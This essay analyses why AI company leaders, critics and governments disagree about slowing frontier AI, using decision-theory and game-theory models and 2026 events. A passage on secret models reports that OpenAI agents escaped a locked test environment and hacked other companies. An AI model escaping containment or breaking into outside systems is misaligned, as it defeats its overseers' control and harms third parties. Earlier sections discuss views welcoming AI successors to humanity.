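Other critics of AI companies think that talk of catastrophe distracts from harm the companies are already doing. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other researchers replied that the letter ignored the exploitation of workers, the taking of data on a huge scale and the concentration of power in a few companies. They wanted rules that would force companies to be open about their systems and answer for their effects. A regulator could pursue both aims, but with limited staff and political support it would have to set priorities, for example by deciding whether an inspector should first check a hiring algorithm or a test for bioweapons.

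The most extreme dispute is over whether humans should stay in charge. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (training AI by trial and error), argued in 2023 that people should prepare for AI to succeed humanity and not fear it. Elon Musk says Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, once called him a "speciesist" for siding with humans. Someone who welcomes AI successors has no reason to slow AI down just to keep humans in control.

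In the earlier model, if a leader thinks being replaced by AI would be no worse than the slowdown itself, *L* is no larger than *C*, so the threshold, *C* / *L*, is at least 100%. No forecast could persuade that leader to support a slowdown to prevent replacement. If the leader thinks replacement would be good, evidence that a slowdown would prevent it is a reason to oppose the slowdown.

### How many of these are really about facts

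Someone who agrees with Friedman could reply that most of these conflicts come from disagreements about facts. Thiel and Yudkowsky may care equally about liberty, for instance, but disagree about whether a global regulator would abuse its power.

This reply is stronger than it may seem, because a forecast can settle a dispute without changing anyone's values, as the forecast of 8% did for A and B. If a global ban would cut the chance of extinction by 10 percentage points and raise the chance of lasting tyranny by only 0.1 points, people who weigh the two dangers quite differently could all support it.

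Historians could help, for example by studying how often governments have kept emergency powers after the emergency ended, or whether nuclear inspectors have expanded their authority. But nobody has run a global AI regulator, so the evidence would be indirect.

Bostrom's warnings about pauses are nearly all predictions. He lists more than a dozen ways a pause could go wrong. Research might move into secret military programmes or to less cooperative countries. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances more abruptly once it ends. A temporary pause might become permanent. People who care about future generations and people who care only about the living both need to know how likely these outcomes are.

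Facts can also narrow the gap between Bostrom's two answers. The 160-year wait assumes that nothing else threatens humanity in the meantime. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) drops that assumption and weighs the danger from AI against other existential risks that build up while humanity waits. Binder was surprised how easily an AI risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, though selfish people should accept even more. If other dangers in the example above had a 1% chance of destroying humanity each year, and a successful launch would end those dangers, somebody who cared about all future generations would wait about eight years instead of 160.

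The other side's answer can change as well. If people became confident that ordinary medicine would soon slow ageing by 90%, most of those alive today could expect to live much longer without superintelligence. Bostrom thinks it might then make sense for them to wait 50 years for it. Forecasts about pandemics and medicine might therefore do more to bring these two sides together than forecasts about AI.

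The reply is only partly right about the critics who emphasise present harms. Gebru and her co-authors regard the catastrophes in the pause letter as hypothetical, so a trusted forecast that gave one of them a 10% chance might change what they want a regulator to do first. But someone who thinks companies owe something to the people they have already harmed won't give up that claim just because another danger turns out to be more likely than they thought.

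Better forecasts can't settle a dispute when people object to an action in itself and not to its consequences. Someone who believes that no government has the right to forbid research into algorithms will object even to a regulator that never abuses its power. Haggstrom would presumably still want the world's consent if the chance of disaster fell to 1%.

The dispute over AI successors depends partly on whether AI systems could have experiences, which sounds like a factual question. An answer could well change minds on either side. For example, someone happy to hand the future to beings who enjoy it may be horrified to hand it to machines that feel nothing. But nobody knows of an event that would settle the question, so forecasters can't be scored on it.

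In the essay for Forethought, Finnveden suggests that AI could help in a different way, by helping people imagine what their moral principles would lead to in practice and teaching them the empirical reasons why they disagree about morality. They could then choose which sources of their moral intuitions to trust. This is consistent with Stevenson's view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he counted facts about where an attitude came from among the reasons that can lead someone to revise it. A man who discovers that he distrusts international bodies because of how his parents talked about the United Nations might start to trust those bodies more, or he might decide that his parents were right.

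## The case that the disputes are about how much risk to accept

Suppose two leaders both prefer a world that AI has made rich to the world as it is now, and prefer the world as it is now to extinction. They also agree that building advanced AI has a 90% chance of making everybody rich and a 10% chance of causing extinction. One builds it and the other refuses, because they differ in how much risk they will accept.

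Ranking the futures doesn't settle the matter, because a ranking leaves out how far apart the futures are. Economists fill in the distances with utility, a number for how good an outcome is. Give extinction a utility of 0, life without advanced AI a utility of *U*₀, and life with it a utility of *U*₁. If AI has a probability *r* of killing everyone, building it is worth the gamble when

(1 − *r*) × *U*₁ ≥ *U*₀, which is the same as *r* ≤ 1 − *U*₀ / *U*₁.

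The right-hand side is the largest risk the leader should accept. A leader who thinks AI would make life twice as good should accept a risk of up to 50%, while one who thinks it would make life 5% better should accept no more than 4.8%.

The formula doesn't completely separate risk appetite from values. It gives the same low number to someone who refuses the gamble because they think great wealth would hardly improve life and to someone who refuses because they think no improvement justifies such a bet.

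### How much risk Jones's model accepts

The economist Charles Jones used this reasoning to work out how long society should keep running a dangerous AI. *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023, published in a journal in 2024) models an AI that makes people 10% richer every year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Society can stop whenever it likes and keep its gains. Jones says the 1% is made up.

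Jones values a year of an average American's life at about $250,000, roughly six times what that person consumes in a year. If another year of AI carries a 1% risk of death, that risk is equivalent to losing 6% of a year's consumption. The year of AI also raises consumption by 10%, so the risk is worth taking. But as people get richer, they have more to lose by dying and less use for extra money. They should stop using AI when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the loss from the risk then equals the 10% gain.

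How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra money stops improving people's lives. Under log utility, a standard assumption in economics, every doubling of income adds the same amount of utility, whether from $20,000 to $40,000 or from $2 million to $4 million. In that case, society should run the AI for 40 years, until people are 55 times as rich, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction over that period. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, society should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the accumulated risk is 4%.

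The facts still matter a great deal in this model. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, another year of AI costs 12% of consumption from the start, and nobody in the model should switch it on. A forecast that could reliably distinguish a 1% risk from a 2% risk could therefore change the best choice from 40 years of AI to none.

### Why the curve matters so much

Economists use a coefficient of risk aversion to measure how fast the benefit of extra money falls as income rises. At a coefficient of 1, which is log utility, each doubling of income adds the same amount of utility. At 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and at 3 it adds a quarter as much.

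At 2 or 3, the gains shrink so fast that they add up to a finite total. With Jones's numbers, life at today's average American income has a utility of 6. Under log utility there is no upper limit. With a coefficient of 2, even infinite wealth gives only 7, and with a coefficient of 3 it gives 6.5. Putting those utilities into the formula above gives the largest acceptable risk for a single jump in income:

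| AI makes everyone | Coefficient 1 (log utility) | Coefficient 2 | Coefficient 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times as rich | 10% | 8% | 6% |
| 10 times as rich | 28% | 13% | 8% |
| 100 times as rich | 43% | 14% | 8% |
| infinitely rich | anything short of certain extinction | 14% | 8% |

The three attitudes lead to similar decisions when the prize is only a doubling of income, but to different decisions when it is enormous. Leaders who expect AI to bring unprecedented abundance therefore have the most room to disagree about how much risk to accept.

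Events can't prove a coefficient wrong as they can a forecast, but people can dislike what their coefficient implies. Jones finds the bottom left corner of the table unappealing and notes that many economists prefer coefficients above 1. A leader who was relaxed about a one-in-three risk might be less so on learning that the same attitude would mean accepting a 99% risk for enough money.

Jones's second model allows for the growth that would happen anyway. Incomes rise by 2% a year without AI, or by 10% a year with AI after a single gamble at the start. The largest acceptable risk is 35% with a coefficient just above 1, 4.9% with a coefficient of 2, and 1.9% with a coefficient of 3.

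### What longer lives change

If AI also halves the death rate, raising average lifespan from 100 to 200 years, those three figures rise to 57%, 29% and 26.5%. There is a limit to how much extra money can benefit people, but a second century of life is worth about as much as the first. Jones describes longer life as "in the same units" as the risk of extinction, since both are about whether people live or die.

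Longer lives also narrow the gap between the three attitudes to risk. When the model includes them, the boldest person accepts only about twice as much risk as the most cautious, down from about 18 times as much. Two leaders with seemingly very different appetites for risk might therefore reach the same decision if they trusted the same forecast about medicine.

Caring more about the future lowers the acceptable risk if AI brings only money. If AI halves the death rate, caring more about the future can raise the acceptable risk above 90%, because all later generations would live longer too. Bostrom's believer in future generations would instead wait 160 years. The results differ because Jones's people must take the gamble now or never, while Bostrom's can wait for research to make it safer. Jones accepts that waiting may be better when the risk is falling.

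In this model the poor should also accept more risk than the rich, because extra money would improve their lives more. With a 2% annual risk and a coefficient of 2, the average American should refuse to start the AI, but by Jones's formula someone on half the average income should run it for about five years and accept a 10% chance of extinction. The people who run AI companies are among the richest alive, so the model implies that they should be unusually cautious, at least when the gain is money.

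Elon Musk said at a demonstration of his company's chatbot in July 2025 that AI would most likely be good for humanity. If it wasn't, he said, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen" (Fortune, 2025). For someone who values seeing what happens for its own sake, no calculation based on income will give the right cutoff for acceptable risk.

### Paying to make the gamble safer

Leaders who disagree about whether to build AI might still agree to spend money on making it safer. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the $10 million value that American agencies place on a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP when they faced a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

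Jones assumes that the chance of extinction over about a decade is 1% and that spending could halve it. In the main case, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year on reducing the risk, even with no value placed on future generations. Across ten million simulations with different assumptions, the best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, also finds a willingness to pay at least 10% of consumption a year to avoid even small risks of extinction.

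In most of the simulations where Jones would spend nothing, the risk is very small or money does little to reduce it. Forecasters can work on estimating both the size of the risk and how much spending would reduce it. But Jones kept the coefficient of risk aversion at 2 in every simulation, so the results don't show how much people with other attitudes to risk would disagree about the budget.

### When nobody knows the odds

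The people in Jones's model know the odds they face, but AI leaders don't, and many people dislike unknown odds more than known ones. In 1961 the American analyst Daniel Ellsberg described two urns, each holding 100 red and black balls. The first holds 50 of each colour, and nobody knows how the second is divided. Many people would rather bet on the first urn whichever colour wins. No single estimate of the chance of drawing red from the second urn can explain that, because anyone who thought it held fewer than 50 red balls should prefer it when black wins.

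Economists call this ambiguity aversion. They often model it by supposing that people consider a range of probabilities and judge each option by the worst of them. Suppose two leaders would both accept a risk of up to 5%, and both think the evidence fits anything from 0.1% to 20%. One builds because the best single estimate seems to be 4%, while the other refuses because he judges the project by the worst case, 20%.

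A forecasting tool could end this dispute without changing the best estimate. If both leaders trusted it and it narrowed the range to between 3% and 5%, the second would build too. A tool that gave only the figure of 4% would give the first leader no new information and probably wouldn't reassure the second.

Ambiguity aversion doesn't always favour slowing down, since nobody knows the odds of a slowdown going wrong either. A leader who judges each option by its worst case might fear a rival using AI to impose a lasting dictatorship as much as human extinction.

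*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes asking experts for two numbers in addition to the usual probability. Belief measures the strength of the evidence that something will happen. Plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence that it won't.

In Lohn's example, someone has seen only three sides of a six-sided die. One has a star and two are blank. The person could reasonably give three different answers about the chance of rolling a star. Belief is 1/6, because only one side certainly has a star. Plausibility is 4/6, because the three unseen sides might all have stars too. The person might also give a probability of 1/3, the share of stars among the sides they have seen.

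Two experts can likewise both put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 25% while having very different amounts of evidence. One may have plenty, with a quarter of it pointing to catastrophe and the rest pointing away. The other may have very little, split in the same proportions. Belief and plausibility are both 25% for the first expert. For the second, in Lohn's illustration, belief is 0.1% and plausibility is 99.7%.

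Lohn applied this to the sceptics and worried experts of the 2023 experiment, whose starting probabilities were about 250 times apart. Both groups could have had a belief of 0.05%. If the sceptics had strong evidence against a catastrophe and the worried experts had hardly any, plausibility would be about 50% for the sceptics and almost 100% for the worried experts. Lohn doesn't think this is what happened, because the reasons the two groups gave suggest that their beliefs also differed.

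Two leaders could accept both of Lohn's numbers and still disagree about which to act on. One who wants strong evidence before restricting a technology will act on the number for belief, while a more precautionary leader will act on the one for plausibility. The mathematician Olle Häggström in effect uses plausibility when he argues, in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), that developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model.

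But plausibility is high for almost anything that people don't understand well, including the dangers of a slowdown. Someone who consistently acted on plausibility could end up rejecting both the technology and a ban on it. Lohn offers the two numbers mainly as a clearer way to talk about risk, and concedes that they may be less accurate than ordinary probabilities, which forecasters have more practice giving.

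### What risks people say they would accept

Aaronson, who studied how long it takes two people to agree, uses the term "Faust parameter" for the largest risk of extinction from AI that someone would accept. He puts his own at 2%. According to Häggström, Aaronson accepts this much risk because many other things threaten humanity and AI might save people from them.

Häggström won't say how much risk he would accept, but says it is far below the current risk, which he puts in double-digit percentages. He adds that if a 2% risk is acceptable for one new model, it is presumably acceptable for the next, and for every rival's model too. After 35 releases at 2% each, humanity would more likely be extinct than alive. Two leaders who both say "2%" may therefore disagree widely if one means a single release and the other means the whole AI transition.

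Many members of the public would accept less risk than Aaronson would. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports a survey of 933 Australians. Half would reject even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for a solution to climate change and 20 more years of life. By the previous section's simple count of expected years, the 20 years alone would justify a risk of up to 33% for someone with 40 years left. Eighty per cent of respondents would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support even a 50-year delay.

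The survey gave all respondents the same odds, but they split about evenly on the 1% gamble. Some of that disagreement may come from values, since respondents who care about future generations have more to lose. Some respondents may also not have believed that AI would deliver the 20 years.

People also don't always act on such answers. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 American voters, 27% of whom thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. Only 6% of all the voters put AI among their top two issues. A politician would expect voters to demand a slowdown or to vote on something else, depending on whether they had read only the Australian survey or only the American poll.

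Leaders of AI companies talk more readily about the size of the risk than about how much of it they would accept, and none of the statements below includes a limit. Musk has put the risk as high as 20%, close to Amodei's 25%. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the underlying risk "actually pretty high" in an interview quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), though he expects people to rally as the danger grows. Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind told Fortune (2026) that the chance of extinction is "not zero" and that anything more precise would be a guess.

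Their conduct doesn't show how much risk they would accept either. Musk may be building AI because he would accept a 20% risk, or because he thinks others would build it without him. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team there, publicly backed him. Hubinger put the chance of extinction within a decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). The two men seem to agree about the danger, but Hubinger may have stayed because he tolerates more risk than Coxon, or because he thinks he can reduce it better from the inside.

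### A 1% chance and a 25% chance

In the same 2023 experiment, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, one of the sceptics compared a 1% forecast of an event that would kill 60% of humanity with a 25% forecast. This forecaster thought both risks were far too high and therefore called for the same policy. With eight billion people alive, the 1% chance means 48 million deaths on average, about seven times the worldwide Covid-19 toll that Jones cites, and the 25% chance means 1.2 billion.

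If most leaders thought like this, bringing their forecasts closer together would not change their decisions, because even the lowest forecast would already justify action. We can test the remark on leaders A and B from the first section. A would back a slowdown that cut the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.1 percentage points, while B wanted a cut of more than 5 points. Suppose that a slowdown would remove a quarter of whatever risk there is. If the risk is 1%, the cut is 0.25 points, and if it is 25%, the cut is 6.25 points. A backs the slowdown in both cases, as the sceptic said, but B backs it only in the second, so B's decision depends on the forecast.

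The sceptic's figure of 1% was also higher than the sceptics' median forecast of an existential catastrophe by 2100, which was 0.12% at the end of the experiment, against 20% for the worried experts. At 0.12%, the same slowdown would cut the risk by 0.03 percentage points, and even A would refuse it. Aaronson's 2% also lies between the two medians, so someone with his limit would carry on if the sceptics were right and stop if the worried experts were.

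More recent forecasts are also close to some of Jones's limits. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 2% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress up to 2030 is slow, and a 10% chance if it is rapid. These catastrophes needn't end in extinction, so the figures aren't strictly comparable with Jones's limits of 1.9%, 4.9% and 35%. But they are close enough to the two lower limits that a better forecast could change some people's decisions.

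Even people who agree that a risk is too high may disagree about how much to do about it. In Jones's spending model, doubling the risk from 1% to 2% raises the best annual budget for mitigation from 15.8% of GDP to 23.2%.

Before paying for a more accurate estimate of the risk, a funder could ask the leaders it hopes to influence, in private if necessary, what estimate would change their minds. A leader who would accept a risk of up to 33% will go ahead with AI whether the estimate is 1% or 25%, and one who would accept at most 0.1% will refuse in either case.

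## The case that the disputes come from rivalry and self-interest

Some leaders might say that no estimate of the danger would change their minds, because no estimate would stop their rivals. When Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by employees of the leading AI companies, he wrote that the world is in a deadly race, which "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". People in this position can agree about the danger, want the same future and tolerate the same amount of risk, yet still keep building, because whoever stops alone gives the lead to somebody else and leaves much of the danger in place.

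### Two versions of the race

Suppose two companies must each decide whether to slow down or race. The numbers below are the payoffs to one of them, and the other faces the same choice.

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow** | 3 | 0 |
| **Race** | 4 | 1 |

Suppose two companies each choose whether to race or slow down. If its rival slows, a company gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. Racing is better in both cases, so both companies race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by slowing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Even a perfect forecast of the rival's choice doesn't help, because it wouldn't change either company's decision to race.

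Now suppose that both companies come to fear a catastrophe, and that this fear cuts the value of racing alone from 4 to 2.

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow** | 3 | 0 |
| **Race** | 2 | 1 |

This is an assurance game. Each company would slow if it knew that the other would. If the rival slows with probability *q*, slowing gives 3*q* on average and racing gives 2*q* + (1 − *q*), so slowing pays when

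3*q* ≥ *q* + 1, which is the same as *q* ≥ 50%.

A forecast of danger can therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which each side prefers to cooperate if it expects the other to. Forecasts of what the rival will do then matter more than further forecasts about AI.

These payoffs leave something out, because a catastrophe caused by one company would also kill the people at the company that slowed down. Suppose a catastrophe is worth −16 to everybody, and that it is equally likely whether one company races or both do. With a 10% risk, racing alone is worth 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 16 = 2, as in the assurance game above. Adjusting the other payoffs from the prisoner's dilemma in the same way gives these results:

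| Chance of catastrophe if anyone races | Value of racing alone | How likely the rival must be to slow before slowing pays |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.8 | Racing always pays |
| 5% | 3.0 | 100% |
| 10% | 2.0 | 47% |
| 20% | 0.0 | 21% |
| 50% | −6.0 | 5% |

A leader who thinks the risk of catastrophe is 1% will always race. If that leader learns the risk is 10%, they will slow down if they see roughly an even chance that the rival will too. But even if the risk were 50%, a leader who is sure the rival will race does slightly better by racing as well, because the catastrophe is just as likely either way.

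That changes if a second racer adds to the danger. If the chance of catastrophe is 10% with one company racing and more than about 15% with two, each should stop even if the other continues. A company deciding whether to stop alone therefore needs a conditional forecast of how much its own racing adds to the risk.

A rival's choice is awkward to forecast because it may depend on the forecast. Suppose two companies in the assurance game both trust the same tool. If it gives each an 80% chance of slowing, both slow, and if it gives each a 20% chance, both race. The tool's Brier score is 0.04 in either case, so no one can use its accuracy to judge which forecast would have been better to publish.

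A slowdown is harder to achieve with more companies. If five are racing and a single holdout would spoil the slowdown, each will slow down only if it thinks there is at least a 50% chance that the other four all will. If those four decide independently, each must be about 84% likely to slow down.

John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed the employees' statement partly because it helps establish common knowledge that coordination may be necessary. Common knowledge matters here for much the same reason as in Aumann's theorem. A company that privately favours a joint slowdown will still race if it doesn't know that its rivals favour one too, or suspects that they don't know its view.

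### Why rivals miss a deal that would suit them both

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why countries fight when fighting destroys things that both sides want. In one of his examples, two countries are dividing $100. War would cost each country $20 and give each a 50% chance of winning the whole sum, so it is worth $30 to each on average. Both should therefore prefer any split that gives each more than $30. In an AI race, the risk of catastrophe corresponds to the $20, so there should likewise be deals that both sides prefer to racing.

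Fearon found two main reasons why rational leaders might fail to reach such a deal. They may have private information and a motive to misrepresent it, or they may be unable to commit to keeping the deal. He also considered disputes over indivisible things, such as a throne, but found this explanation less convincing. Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that these disputes are commitment problems too.

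Forecasts can help with private information. If both countries in the example feel certain of victory, each values war at $80, and no division of $100 will satisfy them both. At least one of them must be wrong, and a trusted forecast that gave each an even chance would make a deal possible again. A forecast could help in the same way if Washington and Beijing each expected to win the AI race outright.

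But the two sides could correct such mistakes themselves by comparing what they know, and Fearon asked why they don't. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, and most European observers agreed. Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances at 50%, provided it attacked at once. The Japanese had better intelligence and knew how much their army had improved. The Russians would have had no reason to believe them if they had said so, and explaining their plan of attack might have ruined it. A forecaster working from public information would probably have predicted a Russian victory too.

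AI companies also keep some models secret, and a forecaster who doesn't know about them may misjudge who is ahead. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, as Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The model involved was an internal one that OpenAI never meant to release, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026).

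Asking a rival about its intentions may not help. In July 1914 Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect, because German leaders expected Russia to bluster whether or not it meant to fight. A company's promise to slow down has the same weakness. In both the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game, a company benefits if its rival slows, even if it intends to race, so it has a reason to promise restraint either way.

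Fearon was more hopeful about assurance games, which he thought a few countries could easily solve by talking if coordination really were their only problem. But AI companies also cannot be sure which game the others are playing. A signal is informative only if sending it has a drawback large enough to deter a less determined company.

The commitment problem can remain even when both sides know everything. In Fearon's example of two gunslingers, each prefers peace to a fight but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise not to shoot. People who play a prisoner's dilemma many times can sometimes cooperate by punishing cheats in the next round, but the gunslingers can't rely on this because the one who is shot dead can't retaliate.

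Fearon also shows how a predictable shift in power can cause a war. In a simplified version of his model, two countries, Northland and Southland, share $100 a year for ten years. If they fought this year, each would have an even chance of winning the whole $1,000, at a cost of $20. From next year, Northland's chance of winning would be 90%. Both countries know all this.

An even split every year would give each country $500, while a war now is worth only $480. But Northland can't guarantee that it will keep sharing equally. Next year Southland would expect only $70 from fighting (10% of the remaining $900, minus $20), so Northland could offer it little more than that. Even if Southland got all $100 this year, it could count on only about $170 in total. So it attacks now, even though the two countries agree on every probability.

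Superintelligence could shift power even more sharply. A country about to build it might promise to share the benefits, but nobody could make it keep the promise afterwards. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's two explanations to this situation and treats commitment as the more serious problem. A more accurate forecast of the shift wouldn't solve the commitment problem, and might lead a rival to attack sooner.

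Powell adds that private information is often a poor explanation for long conflicts. AI companies have competed for years, hiring one another's staff and studying one another's products. If ignorance about rivals were the main obstacle to a slowdown, that obstacle should be smaller by now.

Some people have proposed ways to make up for the lack of an enforcer. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, September 2026) asked the companies to negotiate a common pace that outsiders could verify. Amodei wants every leading company to let outside evaluators work inside it with roughly the access of an employee, and compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. Karpf (2026) objects in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious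 penalties. Evaluators could still reduce the problem of private information. A forecasting tool could then estimate how likely each company is to keep its word, but it couldn't provide the penalties for companies that don't.

### The race in 2026

If rivalry explains what the leaders do, those who fear AI most should be willing to slow down together but do little alone. Most of what they did in 2026 fits this pattern.

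The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that in February Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and that critics of the company raised the decision again in November. Amodei criticized rigid safety commitments in June, writing that requirements that hardly matter can take up 95% of a company's compliance effort while the company overlooks some of the biggest risks. That is a good reason to rewrite a list of requirements, but a weaker reason to give up a commitment to pause.

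By then Anthropic was asking for a pause mechanism that would cover everyone. Axios reported that it was the first leading AI company to do so. The employees' statement came out in July, and 1,386 people have signed it, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. The signatories wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together. In a company statement that Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to such work.

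Axios called the companies' position a classic prisoner's dilemma, because any company that slows alone risks defeat. But slowing alone is also the worst outcome in an assurance game, where a company would slow if it knew that all its rivals had. In a prisoner's dilemma it would race anyway, and a signature on a statement doesn't show which of the two a company would do.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei gave two reasons for wanting a slowdown. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the agents that escaped from OpenAI's test had shown how badly a group of agents could behave. He committed Anthropic to accepting outside evaluators whatever its rivals did, but he wanted the companies to agree to limit the pace of progress, with government help where the law made such an agreement difficult. He wrote that a coordinated slowdown would not sacrifice commercial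 advantage or America's lead.

Parekh's *'All Together Now' in AI* (2026) reported that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed by that evening. Huang had dissented two days before, and neither Washington nor Beijing took up the idea. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) said the companies' warnings had met "political intransigence" in Washington. The White House has acted since then, though. Amodei credits it with an accord that recommends steps similar to his evaluators and with setting up a hotline to China for reporting AI incidents.

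In September, the heads of four competing companies endorsed a slowdown, yet at the end of November Amodei was still asking for a law to bring one about. This is probably the best evidence for the rivalry view.

Anthropic then slowed down a little on its own. Amodei announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also moved more than 100 technical employees from making models more capable to work such as alignment, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one.

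Amodei called Anthropic's six-week pause in pretraining "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). But the AI Futures Project, a group that models AI progress, estimates that the pause will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, since Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, adds that the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

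In the same group's model, the 14-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two weeks. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, which would delay it by about two months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The delays are this short because researchers can carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had said in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but on these estimates the waiting period he proposes would add a few months.

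In a strict prisoner's dilemma, Anthropic would not have slowed at all. Its delay is also a weak signal by Fearon's standard. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the news. If investors reward such announcements, a company that cared nothing about safety might make one too. But one morning's trading is limited evidence, and moving 100 skilled people away from the race is harder to fake.

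### Is it regulatory capture?

Sacks is more suspicious of the companies' requests. In September he asked why they need the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*, 2026). After Amodei set out his plan for legislation in November, Sacks called it "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026), accusing Amodei of trying to use regulation for his own company's benefit.

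In both payoff tables, a company that slows down alone gets the worst outcome, which suggests an answer to Sacks's question. But a company that only wanted to hold back its competitors would also ask for a law and refuse to slow down alone, so the request is consistent with either motive. The AI Daily Brief recorded that some critics of the July statement told the companies to just stop, while others accused them of shutting out newcomers.

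The details of the proposed law are more revealing. A speed limit that applies to everyone tends to keep the leading company ahead, and Karpf thinks that company is Anthropic. But Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas. Mowshowitz reports that he also wants companies to remain liable for harm they carelessly cause, even if they have complied with the new rules. A company looking for protection would normally want a single lenient national law and a shield against lawsuits, so Amodei's positions are evidence against Sacks's charge, though they don't refute it.

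### Letting China write the rules

Even if the American companies could hold one another to a slowdown, they would still have Chinese competitors. Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from California, argued in *Congress Shouldn't Stop AI Innovation* (2026) that slowing innovation "will ensure that China writes the rules for the next century" and that no amount of regulation will stop AI development. If he is right that China will race whatever America does, slowing down gives America the worst outcome in both games.

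People who support a slowdown take this argument seriously. Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief AI scientist, signed the July statement but said a slowdown would work only if it were international. China's government didn't seem eager to cooperate. That same week, its commerce ministry accused the United States of "AI hegemonism" and threatened countermeasures in a separate dispute over the copying of American models, according to The AI Daily Brief.

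A country that is ahead can slow down somewhat without losing its lead. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay by every American company would use up about 12% of a 12-month lead or 23% of a 6-month one. But the year or two he hopes to gain would use up the whole lead. To slow down that long, America would need either a longer lead, which he hopes to get by denying China advanced chips, or China's agreement to slow down too.

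Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project think making the risk very small would take many years, so the United States probably needs a deal with China. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China is determined to race anyway, the United States should resume research and go as slowly as it can without losing. This plan makes sense for a country that would slow down if its rival did but doesn't yet know what the rival will do.

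Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. He and Lifland disagree largely about the factual question of how long it will take to make AI safe.

### Money, votes and convenient beliefs

So far, leaders have been assumed to act for a whole company or country. Fearon set aside wars in which leaders enjoy the benefits while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses, although he thought such cases very important in practice. The people who decide on an AI slowdown would also be affected by it differently from everyone else. Karpf observes that Amodei is very worried about AI, but not worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public. Karpf thinks that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest can't be aligned.

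Amodei believes they can be, at least in part. He says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. He also describes a way to make safety an advantage in hiring. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then usually take more interest in the practice. If this works, a careful company attracts talented people and so loses less by slowing down. Mowshowitz likes the idea but suspects that some recruits say what they think Anthropic wants to hear.

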